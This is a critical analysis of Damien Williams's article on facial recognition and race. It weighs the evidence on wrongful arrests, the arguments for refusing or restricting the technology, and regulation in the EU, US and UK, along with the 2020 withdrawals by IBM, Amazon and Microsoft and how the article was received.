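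A 2022 study in *Government Information Quarterly* comes closest to measuring the effect of facial recognition on arrests. Thaddeus Johnson, Natasha Johnson and colleagues compared arrest figures across American police agencies and found that those using the technology "disproportionately arrest Black people", as Johnson and Johnson later put it. They attribute this to a lack of Black faces in training data, officers' belief that the software is infallible, and officers' own prejudices.

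However, the comparison doesn't trace arrests to searches, so it can't establish that the software caused the disparity. Departments that already arrest Black people at high rates may be more eager to buy it. Detroit's 70 searches could hardly have changed the racial make-up of the thousands of arrests that police make in a large city. The finding is better evidence about which departments use facial recognition than about its effects.

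Known wrongful arrests are more direct evidence, though there are few. Capital B counted seven at one point, all of Black people. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the total at over a dozen that June, but the racial breakdown of that total is unclear. All these counts are probably too low, since a suspect may never learn that a facial recognition search took place.

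Most of the Black people in the known cases are men. Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant, is an exception. If software bias were the main cause, we would expect more women, given the British results. The products differ, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the view that police decisions about whom to look for matter at least as much as bias in the software.

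In most of these cases an officer also failed to make an obvious check. Police arrested Robert Williams at his home near Detroit in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches. He says in *Flawed facial recognition I did nothing wrong I was arrested anyway* (Common Dreams, 2021) that state police had matched a "blurry, shadowy image" from the shop to an old driver's licence photograph. The photograph was not a mugshot, so an unfair arrest record did not put him in the gallery.

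More accurate facial recognition might have prevented the arrests of Angela Lipps and Alain Vizcay Osorio, but so might a detective who checked where each suspect had been. US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (2026). In Kentucky, prosecutors dropped a cheque fraud case against Vizcay Osorio after he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

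### Against adding more Black faces

Before Williams, Hassein (2017) had also rejected the idea of fixing the bias by adding more Black faces to the data. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein, a programmer who wants to abolish police and prisons, asked who would benefit from software that reliably identified Black people. He pointed out that Baltimore police had used facial recognition to identify people in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death in 2015, and suggested that being hard to recognise might give Black people some temporary protection.

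In The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way* (2019), Zoé Samudzi called the argument from wrongful arrests well-meaning but misguided. In her view, American prisons exist less to hold the right people than to maintain a pool of cheap labour, so greater accuracy is "at best, a pyrrhic victory". She also used the phrase "fitting the description" nearly two years before Williams used it in his title. Williams cites neither writer.

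The test results count against the idea that poor recognition protects people. Missed matches hide some people the police want, but false matches expose innocent people to suspicion. In the invented example, the unrepaired software finds nobody in 200 of the searches for B and names 50 wrong people. Software does not protect a Black woman whose photograph is in a British police gallery if it confuses her with strangers. Samudzi can answer that better software will not reduce arrests of innocent people by police who don't much care whether they have the right person. But the police in the known cases generally released people once the mistake became undeniable, though often far too late, which suggests that accuracy makes some difference.

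How developers collect the extra faces raises a separate problem. The AI Now Institute describes researchers offering Black homeless people five-dollar Starbucks gift cards for facial scans, and asks whether anyone should gather more data on people who are already heavily watched. Google was behind the project and said it wanted the scans to help unlock its phones. In MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition*, the activist Malkia Cyril objects to the goal as well as the method, saying nobody should want to make such an invasive system easier to use against people of colour.

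Williams similarly objects that Black, disabled and queer people whose measurements become training data would remain subject to the systems built with that data. But giving a developer a photograph for training does not make someone a candidate in a police search, and a developer could pay willing volunteers properly, which it could not do with the people in a mugshot gallery. Fair collection would answer the complaint about exploitation but not Cyril's, because the volunteers would still be improving a tool that police could use on other Black people who had never agreed to it.

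## Whether facial recognition should be built at all, and how the article was received

Williams's claim that facial recognition is unjust at its core is hard to reconcile with his call for a reckoning with society first, because a fault that social change can cure is not really at the technology's core. He could mean that engineers should stop building it permanently, or only until society has changed. On the second reading, the argument is about what has to change first and who decides that it has.

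### Never or not yet

In later statements, Williams mostly argues that facial recognition should not be built yet. In *52. Algorithmic discrimination with Damien Williams* (February 2021), the podcaster Ben Byford asked him whether it would still be a good idea if the data covered more people and American policing were less biased. Williams replied that "the antecedent conditions have to all be drastically different". Since nobody can undo the history, he said, the whole culture would have to confront it and repair the damage before the software could "maybe" operate without doing vast harm to justice.

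He leans the other way in *Why AI Research Needs Disabled and Marginalized Perspectives*, a talk from about the same time. There he credits Ruha Benjamin with the view that some things perhaps shouldn't be developed, "because there's no just way to develop them in the world".

Williams reused much of the article in his dissertation, *Belief, Values, Bias, and Agency* (2022), where he says that we should perhaps avoid some technologies completely "until we can seriously reckon with their implications". He also rewrote the article's ending and dropped the phrase "unjust at their core". In the new version, anyone who commissions, designs or regulates such a technology must reckon with the unjust society around it and "seek to reconfigure" it. That sounds more like a duty on people doing the work than a condition for starting it. But elsewhere in the dissertation he still lists current facial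 recognition among the systems to abolish and replace, and says there is no need for a more accurate version.

Williams says "not yet" but never explains how anyone could tell when the time had come. In the dissertation he welcomes a call from the UN human rights office for a moratorium on dangerous AI systems until adequate safeguards exist, but complains that its report never explicitly names racism or sexism. His own condition is no more precise. A government could announce that the reckoning was over long before most Black citizens agreed, and if everyone had to agree, the time would in practice never come.

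Williams's chapter *On Bullshit Engines' Politics* (2026) is mainly about chatbots and mentions facial recognition only briefly. He argues that neither AI nor its present forms are inevitable, and that people could build these systems around better values. He asks for informed consent from the people whose information becomes training data and from the populations the systems are used on. A murder suspect is unlikely to consent to a search, so in policing this could only mean a community's consent, perhaps through a vote. If he would accept that, he is closer to restriction than the article suggests.

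The chapter builds on Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which helps show what the stronger claim would require. Winner argued that designers can build a political preference into something they could have made differently. His best-known example is Robert Moses, who supposedly made the bridges over New York parkways too low for the buses that poor and Black residents used, though Williams acknowledges that critics dispute the story. Winner also argued that some technologies need a particular kind of politics to work at all, as an atomic bomb needs a rigid chain of command.

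Williams's evidence about film, cameras and training data, like the story of the bridges, shows people making bad choices when better ones were possible. To prove that facial recognition is inherently unjust, he would have to show that it cannot work without unjust institutions, just as the bomb cannot work without a chain of command. He doesn't attempt this in any of these works.

### How far the claim reaches

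Williams condemns facial recognition and biometrics without saying which uses he means. In the interview with Byford, he says that facial recognition "is most often used against people in minority groups". This is surely wrong by number of uses, because the most common use by far is people unlocking their own phones. That is a one-to-one check, with no suspect and no gallery, and little in Williams's argument seems to count against it as long as the stored face stays on the phone.

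Identity checks by governments are a harder case. Lawless (2023), in *Biometrics, presents, futures*, describes earlier research on a South African scheme that used biometrics to identify welfare claimants and ran into technical faults and allegations of corrupt contracts. A missed match at a benefits office could leave a poor person without income, even if the police are never involved. Williams makes a similar point about airport body scanners, which flag transgender travellers and people with ostomy bags (pouches that collect waste after surgery) because their bodies differ from the bodies the machine is designed for. These are injustices, but better design, trained staff and an easy way to appeal could remedy much of the harm.

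The search for a missing child is probably the most difficult example for Williams. Police often run this one-to-many search, but nobody in a gallery of missing children is a suspect, and the child usually benefits from a correct match. His wider claim about biometrics is even weaker against identifying the dead, because it is hard to see how telling families who has died is unjust at its core. Lawless reports that someone at a conference cited the identification of victims of the 2004 Asian tsunami as an example of the public good that biometrics can do.

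Williams could answer that finding missing children gives police a sympathetic reason to buy a tool they will soon use on suspects. That may well happen, but his objection would then rest on a prediction that institutions won't keep to limits on the tool, not on a fact about the software.

### Who should decide

In the abstract of *Fitting the description*, Williams says that marginalized people have to prove their marginalization and should be in a position to change things. The body of the article hardly returns to either point. He gives no example of someone having to prove their marginalization, and does not say what position he has in mind or how anyone would reach it.

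Robert Williams's interrogation would have been a good example. In an account that Democracy Now! broadcast in June 2020, he describes holding the suspect's picture next to his own face and telling the detectives that it was not him. One of them answered, "The computer says it's you." The police released him nearly 30 hours after arresting him. In the Byford interview, Damien Williams gives another example, of disabled Americans whose benefits an algorithm had cut and who could not find out why until the ACLU sued.

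Williams develops the idea about authority in his later talk and dissertation. In the talk, he says that marginalized people should be at the forefront of developing AI, not merely a source of opinions. He tells the story of the Gallaudet Eleven, deaf men whom NASA studied in the early years of spaceflight because their inner ears worked differently. NASA used the findings to prepare astronauts but had never sent a deaf astronaut into space. In the dissertation, Williams asks organizations to give marginalized people "meaningful oversight and authority" over the issues that most affect them.

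This is a good principle, but it may not lead to refusal. Black residents disagree about policing, as everyone does, and some of those who live with the most violence may want the police to have a face search under strict rules. Williams does not discuss what should happen if a board of such residents approved one. He would have to accept their decision or explain why their experience counted for less than his argument.

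### The case for restriction

Advocates of restriction can accept nearly everything Williams says about the police and still reject his conclusion. Their best argument concerns the power that facial recognition gives police, not its errors. In *Abstracting Injustice*, Huynh-Watkins and Newell (2024) borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. The usual example is an enslaved person with a kind master. A police force that can search for any face whenever it likes has this power even over people it will never arrest, and perfectly accurate software would increase that power.

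This explains what could be wrong with an accurate search better than Williams's history does. It also suggests a remedy, because on Pettit's account people are not dominated by interference they control. If the public can set the terms of a search, inspect the records and challenge the result, the police may be able to use the same software legitimately.

Several rules could help. A warrant requirement would make an officer explain to a judge why a search was necessary before running it on a gallery of mostly innocent people. A corroboration rule would require other evidence before an arrest. A ban on live scanning would stop the police from checking everyone who walks past a camera. Published records would show whom the police searched for and how often they were wrong.

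Detroit shows how specific such rules can be. In June 2024 the city settled Robert Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. Officers also may not put the person it names into a photo line-up without independent evidence linking that person to the crime. This second rule addresses the problem in Trevis Williams's case, where the witness chose a face the software had already selected. The city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which police had used a facial recognition search to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

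Huynh-Watkins and Newell write that the system has "no mechanism of accountability". The settlement is one, but it took a wrongful arrest and more than four years to get.

The European Union's AI Act is strictest about live facial recognition. Lawless quotes a representative of the European Parliament who said in 2022 that members were split "fifty-fifty" between wanting more bans and thinking the planned rules were enough. Under the compromise they reached, which has applied since February 2025, police may use live facial recognition in public places only to look for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve the use in advance. The Act also forbids companies to build face databases by indiscriminately copying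 pictures from the internet.

The Act is less strict about searches of recorded images, the kind of search that led to Robert Williams's arrest. Once its delayed rules for high-risk systems take effect, police will need authorization for many of these searches, but not for a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The Act would therefore probably have allowed Detroit's search, though not an arrest based on the result alone.

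American law on facial recognition varies by state and city. In the week that Robert Williams's story became public, two senators introduced a bill to stop federal law enforcement from using the technology, and Boston's city council voted unanimously for a local ban. Congress did not pass the bill. By the start of 2025, about fifteen states had limited police use. Montana, for example, generally requires a warrant, while Maryland restricts searches mainly to serious crimes.

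British police have relied on their general powers to use facial recognition, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. It found that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework and made clear that it wanted the police to use the technology more.

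Events in New Orleans support Williams's pessimism about such rules better than anything in his article. The city banned facial recognition in 2020, then allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. From 2023, a private camera network sent officers live alerts when it recognized a wanted person, bypassing the checks the council had written into the law. The police chief did not pause the alerts until 2025. But a police force that evades a warrant requirement may also evade a ban. A ban does have one practical advantage, because police who may not run any search cannot pass off a forbidden one as permitted.

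Wienroth (2020), in *Value beyond scientific Validity*, proposes a way for police, scientists and the public to argue about such decisions. His article appeared in the same special issue as Williams's and uses forensic genetics as its example. He suggests judging a technology by its reliability, utility and legitimacy. For a face search, this would mean asking whether it finds the right person, whether that helps an investigation, and whether the people affected accept police use of it. A search could be reliable and useful but still illegitimate, so Wienroth's approach can lead to rejecting a technology without assuming at the outset that it should be rejected.

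Wienroth's test depends on a fair discussion, and Williams doubts that there will be one, because he thinks prejudice has already influenced which technologies governments pay for. Lawless gives Williams some support, having found that enthusiasts at biometrics events between 2019 and 2022 often spoke of the need to educate the public about the benefits. Organizers who treat every objection as ignorance will not learn much about legitimacy from a discussion. Still, these doubts are a reason to hold the discussion before the police buy anything and to let residents say no, rather than to skip it.

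### What the companies did after June 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced some form of withdrawal from facial recognition within a week in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder. In *Fitting the description*, Williams treats the announcements as a small sign that companies had begun to rethink the technology, but he distrusts them and wants people to keep asking the companies, "What do you count as policing?" The companies' promises differed, and their later conduct justified his question.

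| Company | Promise in June 2020 | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | It no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling | In 2023 it won a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | One-year pause on police use of Rekognition, with exceptions for groups that look for trafficked or missing children | It extended the pause indefinitely in 2021; its Ring doorbells began recognizing familiar faces in 2025 |
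| Microsoft | No sales to US police departments until a national law grounded in human rights exists | In 2024 it barred US police from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition |

Williams describes IBM's promise as the most stringent, saying the company would stop all research and refuse to support other firms' products. IBM's letter to Congress did not go that far. IBM later said that the British contract was consistent with the letter because the system was not for mass surveillance. The letter's wording may allow the contract, but most people would have thought that a company leaving facial recognition would not take it.

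Amazon's position also depends on what counts as police use. In early 2024 a US government inventory showed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon said this did not break its pause, which covered comparing faces in criminal investigations but not the software's other functions. The owner of a doorbell that recognizes visitors can also give its footage to the police, although the doorbell isn't a police system.

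Microsoft seems to have kept its promise, but the promise was about police departments, and it was unclear whether it also covered federal agencies. Williams points out that the company had recently tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration. In the dissertation, he changes this to say that Microsoft "partnered" with the agency and provided the technology, which overstates what the ACLU had reported. He also links Microsoft to policing in the Gaza blockade, but the reporting he cites was about the West Bank and AnyVision, an Israeli company in which Microsoft had invested. Microsoft had already announced in March 2020 that it would sell its stake.

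None of this did much to reduce the supply of face searches. Specialist firms such as NEC, Idemia, Cognitec and Clearview AI continued to sell to the police, and the three companies that withdrew had never dominated that market. Voluntary refusal may have made the technology less respectable, but it would work as Williams wants only if nearly every supplier joined in, and any holdout would gain customers. Only a law could stop that, so those who favour refusal need legislation as much as those who favour restriction do.

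### The article's reception

The published responses to the article are short and friendly. In *Public engagement in contested political contexts*, Conley and York say that Williams asks a "challenging question" and points out that "an innovation might need to be abandoned". They compare this with the conclusion of a 2016 paper by Evelien de Hoop, Auke Pols and Henny Romijn on the limits of responsible innovation. Williams doesn't make this comparison, and cites the 2016 paper only in passing, for other limitations of responsible innovation. Conley and York's reading is milder than the article, since one can abandon a project for many reasons without thinking the technology unjust at its core.

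Conley had a prior connection to Williams, who names her in his dissertation acknowledgements among the people who urged him to take his work into STS in 2016.

The Bassetti Foundation, which promotes responsible innovation, reviewed the special issue and called Williams's contribution "A chilling read!" Its reviewer summarizes his history of photography and raises no objections to it or to the rest of the article. The reviewer also usefully compares him with Rebecca Monteleone, another contributor, who asks whether health care can innovate responsibly while treating disability as an undesirable pathology.

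Williams reproduces long passages of the article in his dissertation, and in the notes to his talk he refers readers to it for the history of turning Black bodies into data. Its influence on other people is harder to trace. Lawless discusses both biometrics and responsible innovation but cites neither Williams's article nor Wienroth's contribution to the special issue. Huynh-Watkins and Newell cite a "Williams 2020", but this is Robert Williams's account of his own arrest, which anyone counting citations by surname and year could easily mistake for Damien Williams's article.

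Nobody seems to have published a direct criticism of the article. The objections in this section come from the wider debate over facial recognition, and Williams has had little occasion to answer them or to say whether his claim covers uses such as unlocking a phone or finding a missing child.
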